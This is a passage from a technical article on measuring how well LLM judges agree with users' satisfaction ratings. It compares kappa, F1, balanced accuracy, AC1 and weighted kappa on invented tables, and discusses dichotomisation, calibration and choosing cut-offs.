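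A report that lists three of these coefficients for binary labels therefore presents the same evidence three times. It is less clear how often this happens. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on LLM judges and similar evaluators, and classified 11 as mainly about graded scores, 7 about pairwise comparisons, 3 about binary verdicts, 2 about panels of judges and 1 about several categories. The papers that reported several correlations generally did so for graded scores, where the coefficients do differ. The risk is greatest for a team that computes correlations on the full scale, converts the scores to binary labels and then reruns the same code.

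### Kappa, phi and the rate of flagging

Kappa can differ from phi, but never by being larger in absolute value. The two have the same numerator apart from a factor of 2, and their denominators use the same two products. Multiplying each side's dissatisfied total by the other side's satisfied total gives 80 × 432 = 34,560 and 68 × 420 = 28,560. Kappa divides 13,560 by the ordinary average of these products, and phi divides it by their geometric mean, the square root of one times the other:

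kappa = 13,560 / 31,560 = 0.430

phi = 13,560 / 31,417 = 0.432

The ordinary average of the two products is never smaller than their geometric mean, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. Kappa and phi are equal only when both are zero or when the products are equal, which happens when people and the evaluator call the same share of turns dissatisfied. Here the shares are 16% and 13.6%, so the two coefficients are very close.

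Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa alongside accuracy because the gap between kappa and phi reflects this mismatch. But the gap doesn't show which side flags more, and it stays small until the rates differ a lot. Comparing the two totals, 80 and 68, is simpler and more informative.

### The same F1 from a strict and a lenient evaluator

Accuracy, F1, kappa and phi cannot show whether an evaluator is too strict or too lenient, because they stay the same when the numbers of misses and false alarms are swapped. If the invented evaluator had missed 30 turns and raised 42 false alarms, with the other two counts unchanged, recall would rise from 47.5% to 55.9% and precision would fall from 55.9% to 47.5%, but none of the four statistics would change.

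Two evaluators can have the same F1 on the same turns and still differ greatly. Suppose a stricter evaluator labels the 500 invented turns, correctly identifying 57 of the 80 dissatisfied ones and raising 85 false alarms.

| | Original evaluator | Stricter evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied turns missed | 42 | 23 |
| False alarms | 30 | 85 |
| Dissatisfied F1 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
| Accuracy | 85.6% | 78.4% |
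| Kappa | 0.430 | 0.388 |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.2% | 75.5% |

The two evaluators tie on F1, but the original has higher accuracy and kappa, while the stricter one has higher balanced accuracy. A team that has people check every flagged reply might well prefer the stricter evaluator, since reading 74 more turns would find 19 more dissatisfied users. The original might suit a team that automatically apologises to every user flagged as dissatisfied.

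The same problem arises when language models select papers for literature reviews. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports how many relevant papers each model wrongly excluded, because models with similar F1 scores can miss very different numbers of them. An evaluation of satisfaction labels can likewise report the number of missed dissatisfied turns. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing all four cells of the confusion matrix, or at least precision and recall. Publishing all four cells is better because readers can calculate every other binary statistic from them.

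### How the figures move with the base rate

An evaluator's kappa and F1 can differ a lot between two sets of turns even if it is equally good on both. Suppose the invented evaluator always misses 52.5% of dissatisfied turns and wrongly flags 7.1% of satisfied ones. In 1,000 turns with a base rate of 5%, it would catch about 24 of the 50 dissatisfied turns and wrongly flag about 68 of the 950 satisfied ones. Its labels would match the users' on 90.6% of turns, but chance agreement would be 86.8%, so kappa would be (0.906 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), which is 0.289 when calculated from unrounded inputs. The same calculation at other base rates gives the following figures.

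| Base rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "satisfied" | Precision | Dissatisfied F1 | F1 from flagging everything | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.2% | 50% | 86.9% | 0.614 | 0.667 | 0.404 |
| 16% | 85.6% | 84% | 55.9% | 0.514 | 0.276 | 0.430 |
| 5% | 90.6% | 95% | 25.9% | 0.335 | 0.095 | 0.289 |

The evaluator's F1 is highest at a base rate of 50%, the only row where flagging everything scores higher than the evaluator. Its accuracy is highest at 5%, where always answering "satisfied" scores higher. A team that read either column without its baseline would draw the wrong conclusion.

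As the share of dissatisfied turns (the base rate) increases, kappa rises and then falls. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, analyses two raters who are each equally accurate on both kinds of case and better than guessing. Their kappa is highest at a base rate of 50% and drops to zero at either extreme. The invented evaluator is much worse on dissatisfied turns than on satisfied ones, so its kappa peaks at a lower base rate, reaching about 0.45 when 27% of turns are dissatisfied. Below a base rate of about 13%, its false alarms outnumber the dissatisfied turns it catches.

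If an assistant improved until only 5% of its replies disappointed users, kappa would fall from 0.430 to 0.289 even if the evaluator's error rates stayed the same. The error rates would probably change too, since the remaining dissatisfied turns might be milder and harder to spot. A team would need to compare the error rates themselves to tell whether the whole fall comes from the base rate.

### The case for balanced accuracy

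Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that teams should choose LLM judges by balanced accuracy because it does not depend on the base rate. Their argument is based on using judges to compare models. Youden's J is a judge's recall minus its false-dissatisfied rate. If the share of dissatisfied replies rises by some amount, the share the judge flags rises by J times that amount. For the invented evaluator, J is 0.475 − 0.071 = 0.404, so a true gap of 10 points between two assistants would appear as a gap of about 4 points. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

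The choice of statistic can change which judge a team picks. Collot and colleagues compared two judges for detecting safety violations on 1,000 examples, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable replies, while judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Judge B has the higher accuracy and F1, and would also have the higher kappa, at about 0.42 against 0.38, but judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, at 0.81 against 0.75.

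They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of these choices, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked a set of models, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges had error rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, so many were no better than guessing. The advantage of balanced accuracy could be larger or smaller among plausible judges.

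The argument is convincing for comparing assistants, but less so for finding individual bad replies. Judge A flagged 196 examples to catch 63 violations, and judge B flagged 116 to catch 47. Whether catching 16 more violations is worth reading 80 more examples depends on how harmful a missed violation is and how much work each reading takes, and balanced accuracy accounts for neither. It also doesn't show how many flags are wrong when dissatisfaction is rare. At a base rate of 5%, the invented evaluator would still have a balanced accuracy of 70.2%, although about three in four of its flags would be wrong.

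### The dispute over kappa

Statisticians and medical researchers have disagreed for decades about kappa's dependence on the base rate. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes in 1990. In one, two raters agree on nearly every case but have a low kappa because one label is much more common. In the other, kappa is higher when the raters use the labels at different rates.

*On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* illustrates the second paradox with invented tables in which two raters always agree on 80% of cases. Kappa is 0.52 if both raters give the first label to 70% of cases, but 0.62 if one gives it to 60% and the other to 40%. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) extends the result to more than two labels. Raters who use the labels at similar rates would agree more often by chance, so the same raw agreement produces a lower kappa.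 This makes kappa harder to interpret, but it follows from kappa's purpose, which is to measure agreement beyond chance.

Gwet gives an example of the first paradox in which two raters label 125 people positive or negative. Both raters label 118 people positive. Of the other 7, one rater labels 2 negative and the other rater labels the remaining 5 negative. The raters agree on 94.4% of the cases, yet kappa is about −0.02. Gwet considers this absurd and expects such raters to count as highly reliable.

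How to interpret a kappa near zero depends on what the labels are for. Suppose the 125 cases are replies and "negative" means the user was dissatisfied. Two replies disappointed users, and the evaluator flagged five others. It has shown no ability to find dissatisfied users, and a kappa near zero reflects that fairly. With only two dissatisfied cases, though, the result is too uncertain to show that the evaluator is useless, and the remedy is to collect more such cases.

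#### Prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC1

Researchers who distrust kappa have proposed other estimates of chance agreement. Prevalence-adjusted kappa sets chance agreement at 50%, whatever the base rate, so it always equals 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.712 for the invented table. It only rescales accuracy, so it also gives a high score, 0.68, to an evaluator that always answers "satisfied".

Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that raters are certain of some cases and flip a coin for the rest. Only an agreement that involves a coin flip counts as chance. Nobody can observe the coin flips, so Gwet estimates how common they are from how evenly the raters use the two labels. If π is the average of the two sides' dissatisfied shares, the estimated chance agreement is 2π(1 − π). In the invented table, π is (0.16 + 0.136) / 2 = 0.148, so chance agreement is 0.252 and

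AC1 = (0.856 − 0.252) / (1 − 0.252) = 0.807

The evaluator's AC1 is nearly twice its kappa of 0.430. But a program that always answers "satisfied" without reading anything has an AC1 of 0.812, slightly higher than the evaluator's, so a team choosing between them by AC1 would pick that program.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain why this happens. 2π(1 − π) is also the probability that two independent raters with the same label frequencies *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which shrinks as one label becomes more common. For the same raw agreement, a more lopsided base rate raises AC1, even though chance agreement is more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and never agree on a negative one. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest possible with those frequencies,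 which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet measured the bias against a "true" agreement defined by the coin-flipping model, so AC1 was bound to do well. The model also seems a poor fit for LLM judges. When a judge can't determine whether a user was satisfied, it probably gives its usual high score, which is usually right when most users are satisfied.

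AC1 is still popular. Comoretto (2017), in *High agreement and high prevalence*, concludes that using it would always be appropriate. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as the main measure of agreement between people and language models, and the study of literature screening uses it in place of kappa. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports AC1 with raw agreement and kappa, and attributes the low kappas to the paradox. Some of those kappas were exactly 0.000 because one annotator gave every case the same label. Even when AC1 is high, such data can't show whether the annotators would agree on which cases deserve the other label.

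The argument for AC1 is stronger in small samples. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. That stability is of little use if AC1 measures something other than the agreement we want to check. Labels for kappa values, such as "substantial", should not be applied to AC1.

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* proposes reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings. With two labels, these figures are the F1 scores of the two classes, which in the invented table are 0.514 for dissatisfied and 0.915 for satisfied. This seems more useful than replacing kappa with AC1, because it shows the weak result for dissatisfied turns. Kappa is still worth reporting as a summary, as long as the base rate and the two error rates appear beside it.

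### Adding dissatisfied dialogues to a test set

Abolghasemi's experiment, first published as *CAUSE* (2024), shows how much a test set with few dissatisfied turns can miss. Only 40 of the 851 turns in the MultiWOZ test set were dissatisfied. Abolghasemi added 543 dialogues in which GPT-4 had rewritten the last reply to reverse the user's satisfaction and annotators had confirmed the reversal. Of these, 524 were dissatisfied, which raised the dissatisfied share of the test set from about 5% to 40%.

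Four evaluators labelled both sets. BERT and ASAP, a model that tracks changes in satisfaction over a dialogue, were trained on thousands of labelled turns. Zephyr and Mistral, two small open language models, were prompted with a few examples. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

| Evaluator | Accuracy, original set | Macro F1, original set | Macro F1, mixed set | Dissatisfied turns caught, original | Dissatisfied turns caught, added |
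|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.3% | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 524 |
| ASAP | 94.9% | 0.72 | 0.42 | 19 of 40 | 14 of 524 |
| Zephyr | 73.8% | 0.48 | 0.79 | 15 of 40 | 465 of 524 |
| Mistral | 80.1% | 0.51 | 0.80 | 12 of 40 | 429 of 524 |

BERT had the highest accuracy on the original set, 95.3%, because it labelled every turn satisfied. This matches the majority baseline, since 811 of the 851 turns were rated satisfied. Training it on repeated copies of the dissatisfied examples made it label some turns dissatisfied, but its macro F1 on the mixed set was still no higher than 0.46.

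Abolghasemi concludes that the prompted models handle an increase in dissatisfied dialogues better. But the counts suggest that the scores changed mainly because the added dissatisfied turns differed in kind from the original ones, rather than because there were more of them. If ASAP had kept its original error rates, the new base rate would have left its macro F1 almost unchanged, at about 0.73. Its macro F1 fell to 0.42 because it caught 48% of the original dissatisfied turns but under 3% of the added ones. For Zephyr, the base rate alone would have raised macro F1 from 0.48 to about 0.56, and the rest of the rise came from catching 89% of the added cases.

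Abolghasemi also found that, among dialogues where an evaluator judged at least one of the two versions correctly, Zephyr judged both correctly 73% of the time and ASAP less than 2%. The two versions have opposite labels, so an evaluator that gets only one right has given both the same label. ASAP's label therefore hardly ever changed correctly when only the last reply changed, a serious weakness in a program meant to judge that reply.

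However, the added cases may make the language models look more accurate than they are, because replies written to fail are probably easier to judge. ASAP caught more of the original dissatisfied turns than either language model did. Results on a second collection, SGD, were similar, with macro F1 falling from 0.67 to 0.40 for ASAP and rising from 0.52 to 0.84 for Zephyr. All four models are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current LLM judges. The experiment does show why a team that adds dissatisfied cases should report error rates separately for the original and added ones. With a single score for the mixture, readers can't tell whether a change comes from the new base rate or from a new kind of failure.

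### Evaluators that may answer "cannot assess"

Some evaluators may decline to label a turn when the conversation gives too little evidence. Suppose the invented evaluator gains this option and uses it on 60 of the 500 turns, of which human raters labeled 24 dissatisfied and 36 satisfied. Among the other 440, it catches 30 dissatisfied turns, misses 26, raises 18 false alarms and correctly labels 366 turns satisfied. These counts are also invented. The team has to decide how to treat the 60 unlabeled turns before it can calculate agreement.

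| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Turns counted | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 440 | 90.0% | 53.6% | 62.5% | 0.521 |
| Recode as dissatisfied | 500 | 84.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 0.479 |
| Recode as satisfied | 500 | 86.4% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.396 |
| Keep as a third answer | 500 | 79.2% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.362 |

Rao and Callison-Burch argue that these treatments estimate different things, and that none of them is a neutral way of cleaning the data. Excluding the 60 turns shows how good the labels are on the turns the evaluator does label. This result extends to all turns only if the unlabeled turns resemble the others. Here they don't, because 40% of them are dissatisfied, compared with 13% of the rest. The figure can also improve if the evaluator leaves more of the difficult turns unlabeled, so the team should report it with coverage, the share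 of turns that received a label (88% here).

Recoding "cannot assess" gives every turn a label. Counting it as dissatisfied makes sense if a person will read those turns along with the flagged ones, and counting it as satisfied makes sense if nobody will read them. The recall of 67.5% or 37.5% then describes what will happen after deployment, provided that the team follows the same rule.

Keeping "cannot assess" as a third answer is most informative when human raters can give it too, because the comparison then also shows whether people and the judge decline the same cases. In a worked example by Rao and Callison-Burch, people and the judge each decline 20 of 100 cases, but only 10 cases are declined by both. Kappa is 0.42 when declined cases are excluded, 0.39 when they are recoded as the negative label, and 0.37 when all three answers are kept. In the invented case, users always gave a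 rating, so every "cannot assess" counts as a disagreement.

The five correlations are also no longer equivalent when there is a third answer. Pearson's correlation requires a number for each answer, and placing "cannot assess" halfway between satisfied and dissatisfied is an assumption, as is leaving it out. Weighted kappa requires a similar decision about whether answering "cannot assess" for a dissatisfied turn is as bad as calling it satisfied. A team that sends "cannot assess" turns to a person would presumably penalize that answer less.

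Rao and Callison-Burch found in their audit that papers almost never presented their handling of ties, refusals and invalid answers as a deliberate choice. They recommend stating beside every figure how these cases were handled, and tracking the "cannot assess" rate separately because a change in it is often the first visible sign that a prompt has become unstable or the conversations have changed.

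## Why full-scale and binary results can disagree

The invented evaluator's agreement with human ratings is similar on the full scale (linearly weighted kappa of 0.415) and on the binary labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.430 at cut-off 3/4). But a new prompt can easily improve one figure and leave the other unchanged or worse, for reasons that simple arithmetic explains.

### Mean absolute error as the sum of four error rates

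A scale from 1 to 5 can be split into two labels at any of four cut-offs (1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5). If a user rates a turn 2 and the evaluator scores it 5, the evaluator is off by three points, and it would get the label wrong at 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 but right at 1/2. A turn's absolute error equals the number of cut-offs at which the evaluator would mislabel it, so mean absolute error is the sum of the four binary error rates.

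| Cut-off | Mislabelled turns | Error rate | Error rate expected by chance | Binary kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.422 |
| 2/3 | 26 | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.454 |
| 3/4 | 72 | 0.144 | 0.252 | 0.430 |
| 4/5 | 150 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Sum | 256 | 0.512 | 0.875 | |

The error rates sum to 0.512, which is the mean absolute error from the full-scale comparison. Cut-off 4/5 contributes 59% of this error, and cut-off 3/4, which separates satisfied from dissatisfied users, contributes 28%.

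Linearly weighted kappa breaks down in a similar way. At each cut-off, kappa is 1 minus the error rate divided by the rate expected by chance. Linearly weighted kappa is 1 minus the *sum* of the error rates divided by the *sum* of the expected rates. It is therefore an average of the four binary kappas, in which each counts in proportion to its expected error rate:

(0.028 × 0.422 + 0.095 × 0.454 + 0.252 × 0.430 + 0.500 × 0.400) / 0.875 = 0.415

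Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, derives the title's claim for any number of ordered categories from a 2009 result by Vanbelle and Albert. In his example, two pathologists graded 118 tissue slides on a five-step scale from negative to invasive cancer. The weighted kappa is 0.649, and the binary kappas, one for each boundary between adjacent grades, are 0.781, 0.664, 0.459 and 0.655. The lowest, 0.459, is for the boundary between cancer that has stayed in place and cancer that has begun to invade surrounding tissue. The weighted kappa alone does not show that the pathologists agreed least at that boundary.

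The expected error rate is largest where a cut-off splits the ratings about evenly, regardless of how much that cut-off matters to the team. Half the ratings in the invented table are 5s, so cut-off 4/5 gets 57% of the weight and cut-off 3/4 gets 29%. If users and the evaluator gave each of the five scores equally often, cut-off 4/5 would get only 20%. When most ratings are 4s and 5s, a linearly weighted kappa mainly measures how well the evaluator distinguishes 4s from 5s, even though both count as satisfied in the binary label.

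Quadratic weights reduce this imbalance. In the invented table, swaps between 4 and 5 make up 51% of the absolute error and 38% of the squared error, which is still a large share for errors that never affect the binary label.

### Two prompts that improve different things

Suppose the team tries two revisions of the prompt. Revision A halves the number of swaps between 4 and 5 in each direction and changes nothing else. Revision B lowers the evaluator's score to 3 on 20 of the 24 turns that users rated 3 and the evaluator had scored 4, but it also creates 40 new swaps between 4 and 5, half in each direction.

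| | Original | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.512 | 0.382 | 0.552 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.415 | 0.564 | 0.388 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.562 | 0.646 | 0.554 |
| Dissatisfied turns missed | 42 | 42 | 22 |
| Dissatisfied F1 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.690 |

Revision A scores better than revision B on all three full-scale figures, even though it finds no additional dissatisfied users. Revision B finds 20 more but makes all three figures slightly worse. A team that tunes its prompt by weighted kappa and then uses the evaluator to flag bad replies could spend weeks on improvements that make no difference to the flags.

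The four binary kappas would show the problem. Under revision A, kappa at cut-off 4/5 rises from 0.400 to 0.660 and the other three don't change. Under revision B, kappa at 3/4 rises from 0.430 to 0.628, while kappa at 4/5 falls to 0.240. Calculating them requires only the full table of counts, not new ratings.

### What a cut-off discards

Binary labels also hide scoring errors that do not cross the cut-off. At cut-off 3/4, the 24 turns that users rated 3 and the evaluator scored 4 count as errors, but the two turns that users rated 1 and the evaluator scored 3 do not, although those scores are further off. In all, 146 of the evaluator's 218 wrong scores still give the right label.

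MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, describe this as a distortion of the measurement, because it treats cases just either side of the boundary as different and cases far apart on the same side as equal. They were writing about psychologists who split a scale into "high" and "low" before analysing it, a practice they consider rarely defensible.

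Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, had already calculated the price. (This is the Jacob Cohen who devised kappa.) He assumed a bivariate normal model, in which both variables are continuous and bell-shaped and have a straight-line relationship. Cutting one variable in two multiplies the correlation by

h / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For a cut at the median, the factor is 0.3989 / 0.5, or about 0.80. For a cut that puts 16% of cases on one side, like the dissatisfied turns in the invented table, it is about 0.66. A correlation of 0.60 would fall to 0.48 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

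Comparing binary labels with binary labels means cutting both variables, which lowers the correlation more than cutting one. Cohen squared the one-variable factor for this case, but MacCallum and colleagues point out that this is wrong. When both cuts are at the median, a correlation of r becomes (2/π) × arcsin(r), so 0.60 falls to 0.41.

These factors are a poor guide to satisfaction ratings, which are far from bell-shaped. Splitting only the human ratings in the invented table into two classes lowers their correlation with the evaluator's scores from 0.567 to 0.471 at cut-off 3/4 (a factor of 0.83) and to 0.410 at cut-off 4/5 (a factor of 0.72). The cut near the median therefore lowers the correlation more than the cut at 16%, the reverse of the pattern under the normal model. The 80 turns rated 3 or lower are far from the average of 4.26 and account for two-thirds of the variance in the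 human ratings. Cut-off 3/4 separates them from the other turns, whereas cut-off 4/5 puts them in the same class as the 170 turns rated 4.

Cohen noted that splitting scores into two categories can raise the correlation instead of lowering it when the data are very skewed and the relationship is shaped like a step, though he thought such data uncommon in the social sciences. They may be more common here. An evaluator that reliably spots failures but cannot tell an adequate reply from an excellent one has roughly that step-shaped relationship with the human ratings, so it would agree with people better on binary labels than on full-scale scores.

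Chance can also make binary labels agree better than full-scale scores. MacCallum and colleagues drew random samples from a normal population with a true correlation of 0.30 and split one variable at its median. Splitting raised the correlation in 24% of samples of 50 cases and in 4% of samples of 300, although it always lowers the correlation in the population. Better agreement on the labels in a small held-out set is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator has a step-shaped relationship with satisfaction.

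#### Are labels more reliable than scores?

Under the standard model of random measurement error, converting a user's numeric rating to a high or low label makes it less reliable, contrary to the common argument that the label can be trusted even when the exact number can't. MacCallum and colleagues simulated ratings with known reliability and split them at the median. Reliability fell from 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true score, and from 0.60 to between 0.31 and 0.40. When a user's true opinion is near the boundary, a small random error can easily push the rating across it, and that error then appears in the label as a complete change of mind.

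Converting ratings to binary labels also lowers the highest correlation an evaluator can reach. If human ratings have a reliability of 0.60, an evaluator that predicted the true ratings perfectly could reach a correlation of 0.77 with the observed ones. Splitting the ratings at the median lowers that limit to about 0.62. A team that sets the same target for both correlations is therefore setting a much stricter standard for the binary labels.

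Binary labels also carry less information than full-scale ratings. In one of Cohen's calculations, a study needs 84 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30. If one variable is split into two categories at its mean, the study needs 133 cases, and if the split is one standard deviation from the mean, it needs about 190. The exact numbers depend on the normal model, but when two evaluators are compared, a difference that is clear on the full scale may be hard to distinguish from noise on the labels.

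#### When the decision really is binary

Checking binary labels can still be the right choice. Critics of dichotomisation mostly study how strongly two quantities are related, and for that purpose there is no reason to throw information away. But a team that will send every flagged reply to a person needs to know how often the flag is wrong, which a correlation does not measure.

Medical statisticians make roughly the same distinction. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* criticises trials that divide patients into responders and non-responders at an arbitrary point. A weight loss of 4.9% is hardly different from one of 5.1%, yet a 5% cut-off separates them and groups the second with a loss of 20%. The article accepts a cut-off when it determines whether a patient enters hospital or has surgery, even though the analysis loses statistical power.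 *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide to reporting cancer research, likewise says that decisions require categories but statistical analysis does not.

Binary agreement is the main result when the label triggers an action, such as a review or an apology. If the team only wants to put "84% satisfied" in a presentation, the cutoff is more arbitrary and the full-scale results deserve more weight. The scores are worth keeping even when the decision is binary, because they help explain the errors. For example, an error is minor if the evaluator scored 4 and the user gave a 3, but probably not if the evaluator scored 5 and the user gave a 1.

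### Kappa and F1 in the personalised benchmark

The main comparison by Wang and colleagues shows how much full-scale and binary results can differ when the ratings come from real users. The best of their ten methods was the LLM judge with a memory, which is a summary of how the same user had rated earlier replies. The table below ranks the methods by quadratically weighted kappa.

| Method | Quadratic kappa | Dissatisfied F1 |
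|---|---|---|
| Judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Reusing the user's scores for similar earlier turns | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Judge with a detailed general rubric | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Judge with a few scored examples | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Plain judge | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Judge with a rubric for the task | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Judge with a checklist of signs of satisfaction | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Trained BERT model, ordinal version | 0.03 | 0.20 |
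| Judge shown the user's similar earlier turns | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Trained BERT model | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The judge with a memory ranks first on both kappa and F1, but the ranking below it depends heavily on which measure is used. Five of the judges have no information about the user, and their F1 scores range from 0.17 to 0.30. Among these five, the judge with the highest kappa ranks fourth on F1, and the judge with the lowest kappa ranks first on F1.

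Most of the F1 scores are also no better than the roughly 0.27 that flagging every reply would achieve, and only the judge with a memory clearly beats that. The plain BERT model's scores have almost no relationship with the users' ratings, yet its F1 of 0.23 is higher than the plain judge's 0.17. Flagging about 41% of replies at random would achieve the same F1 as BERT.

Reusing a user's earlier scores ranks second on kappa but only fifth on F1. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier scores capture how a person uses the scale but cannot replace a judgment of the reply itself. The decomposition of kappa fits this explanation. When ratings are high, there is most to gain at the 4/5 cut-off, and knowing that one user usually gives 5s and another usually gives 4s helps there. But this knowledge does little to identify which reply disappointed a user.

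Stronger models seem to improve agreement on the full scale more than on the binary labels. In a smaller test with 20 of the users, the researchers replaced the judge's small model, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.4-mini and kept the memory and calibration the same. Kappa rose from 0.337 to 0.420, but F1 rose only from 0.405 to 0.416. This is one comparison on 1,594 turns, and the judge's cut-off stayed at 3/4, which may not have been the best choice for either model. Still, a team that upgraded its judge and reported only kappa would give the impression that the judge had become much better at finding dissatisfied users.

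### When calibration improves the error and lowers F1

The clearest reversal is in Wang and colleagues' results for whole URS conversations. Calibration reduced the error for both prompts they calibrated, but it also lowered F1.

| Evaluator | Mean absolute error | Pearson's correlation | Quadratic kappa | Dissatisfied F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.05 | 0.159 | 0.140 | 0.52 |
| Plain prompt, calibrated | 0.79 | 0.162 | 0.141 | 0.34 |
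| Prompt with memory | 0.83 | 0.231 | 0.187 | 0.54 |
| Prompt with memory, calibrated | 0.73 | 0.236 | 0.207 | 0.46 |
| Memory and task-specific checks | 0.70 | 0.276 | 0.242 | 0.52 |

Calibrating the plain prompt reduced its error by a quarter but also lowered its F1 by a third. The correlation and kappa hardly changed, so the evaluator was about as good as before at telling good conversations from bad ones. Most likely, the plain prompt gave too many low scores and calibration raised many of them to 4 or 5. That brought the scores closer to the human ratings on average but removed flags, including correct ones.

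An evaluator with no ability can show the same reversal. A program could ignore the 500 replies in the invented table and give a 3 to a random 60% of them and a 4 to the rest. It would flag 300 turns and, on average, catch 48 of the 80 dissatisfied ones, for an F1 of 0.25 and a mean absolute error of 1.15. Calibrating the program to give each score as often as users do, still at random, lowers the error to 0.92 because it now gives many 5s and fewer 3s. But it then flags only 80 turns and catches about 13 dissatisfied ones, so F1 falls to 0.16.

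The drop in F1 is only partly due to moving from five scores to two labels. Even on the two labels, calibration raises the random program's accuracy from 43% to 73%, because the program wrongly flags far fewer satisfied turns. Mean absolute error includes the binary error rate at cut-off 3/4, which counts misses and false alarms equally and so falls with this change. F1 doesn't count satisfied turns that the evaluator correctly leaves unflagged. When the flags are little better than random, precision stays close to the base rate however many turns the evaluator flags, so F1 rises or falls mainly with recall.

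Calibration has a different effect when the scores contain more information. For the version of the invented evaluator that scores every reply one point too low, moving the scores back up would raise F1 from 0.41 to 0.51 and halve the mean absolute error. Of the 192 flags this would remove, 160 are false alarms, and the gain in precision outweighs the loss of recall. The URS results are consistent with this. The prompt with memory correlated more strongly with the users' ratings than the plain prompt did, and calibration lowered its F1 by less, 0.08 compared with 0.17.

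Adding information about the user had a more straightforward effect than rescaling. Without calibration, the prompt with memory did better than the plain prompt on every measure in the table. A change that improves correlation, error and F1 together has probably made the evaluator better at judging satisfaction. If one of error and F1 improves while the other worsens, and the correlation does not change, the evaluator is probably just flagging a different number of turns.

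The plain prompt's F1 of 0.52 is not a good reason to skip calibration either. If 35% of the URS conversations had left their users dissatisfied, flagging every conversation would also score 0.52. To decide whether to calibrate, a team would need the false-satisfied and false-dissatisfied rates before and after calibration. If the explanation above is right, calibration raised the false-satisfied rate and lowered the false-dissatisfied rate. Whether that was a good trade depends on how harmful it is to miss a dissatisfied user compared with raising a false alarm.

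## Setting the evaluator's own cut-off and calibrating its scores

A team can change how many turns its evaluator flags as dissatisfied by moving the evaluator's own cut-off, without rescaling any scores. This cut-off need not match the human cut-off, which defines the turns the evaluator should flag. At a human cut-off of 3/4, those are the turns that users rated 1 to 3. If the evaluator often gives a 4 to replies that disappointed users, flagging its 4s as well will catch more of those replies without changing the definition of "dissatisfied".

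### Moving the cut-off on the invented table

The following figures keep the human cut-off at 3/4 and move only the evaluator's. Youden's J is recall minus the false-dissatisfied rate.

| Scores the evaluator flags | Caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 420) | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 4 | 0 | 5% | 100% | 84.8% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Up to 2 | 16 | 4 | 20% | 80% | 86.4% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
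| Up to 3 | 38 | 30 | 47.5% | 55.9% | 85.6% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Up to 4 | 70 | 190 | 87.5% | 26.9% | 60.0% | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Accuracy is highest when the evaluator flags scores up to 2, F1 when it flags up to 3, and J when it flags up to 4. The evaluator and the ratings are the same in every row, so a team has to specify what it wants the flags for before it can choose the best cut-off.

Raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 would lower F1. Flagging another group of turns raises F1 only if the share of dissatisfied turns in that group is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.514, more than 25.7% of the turns scored 4 would have to be dissatisfied, and only 16.7% are (32 of 192). This rule doesn't account for how much missing a dissatisfied user matters to the team.

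### Letting the costs decide

Suppose missing a dissatisfied user is k times as bad as a false alarm. If users are dissatisfied in a share s of the turns with a given score, flagging one of those turns avoids an expected loss of s × k and adds an expected loss of 1 − s. Flagging is worthwhile when k is greater than (1 − s)/s.

| Evaluator score | Dissatisfied turns | Worth flagging if a miss costs more than |
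|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | nothing |
| 2 | 12 of 16 | 0.33 false alarms |
| 3 | 22 of 48 | 1.2 false alarms |
| 4 | 32 of 192 | 5 false alarms |
| 5 | 10 of 240 | 23 false alarms |

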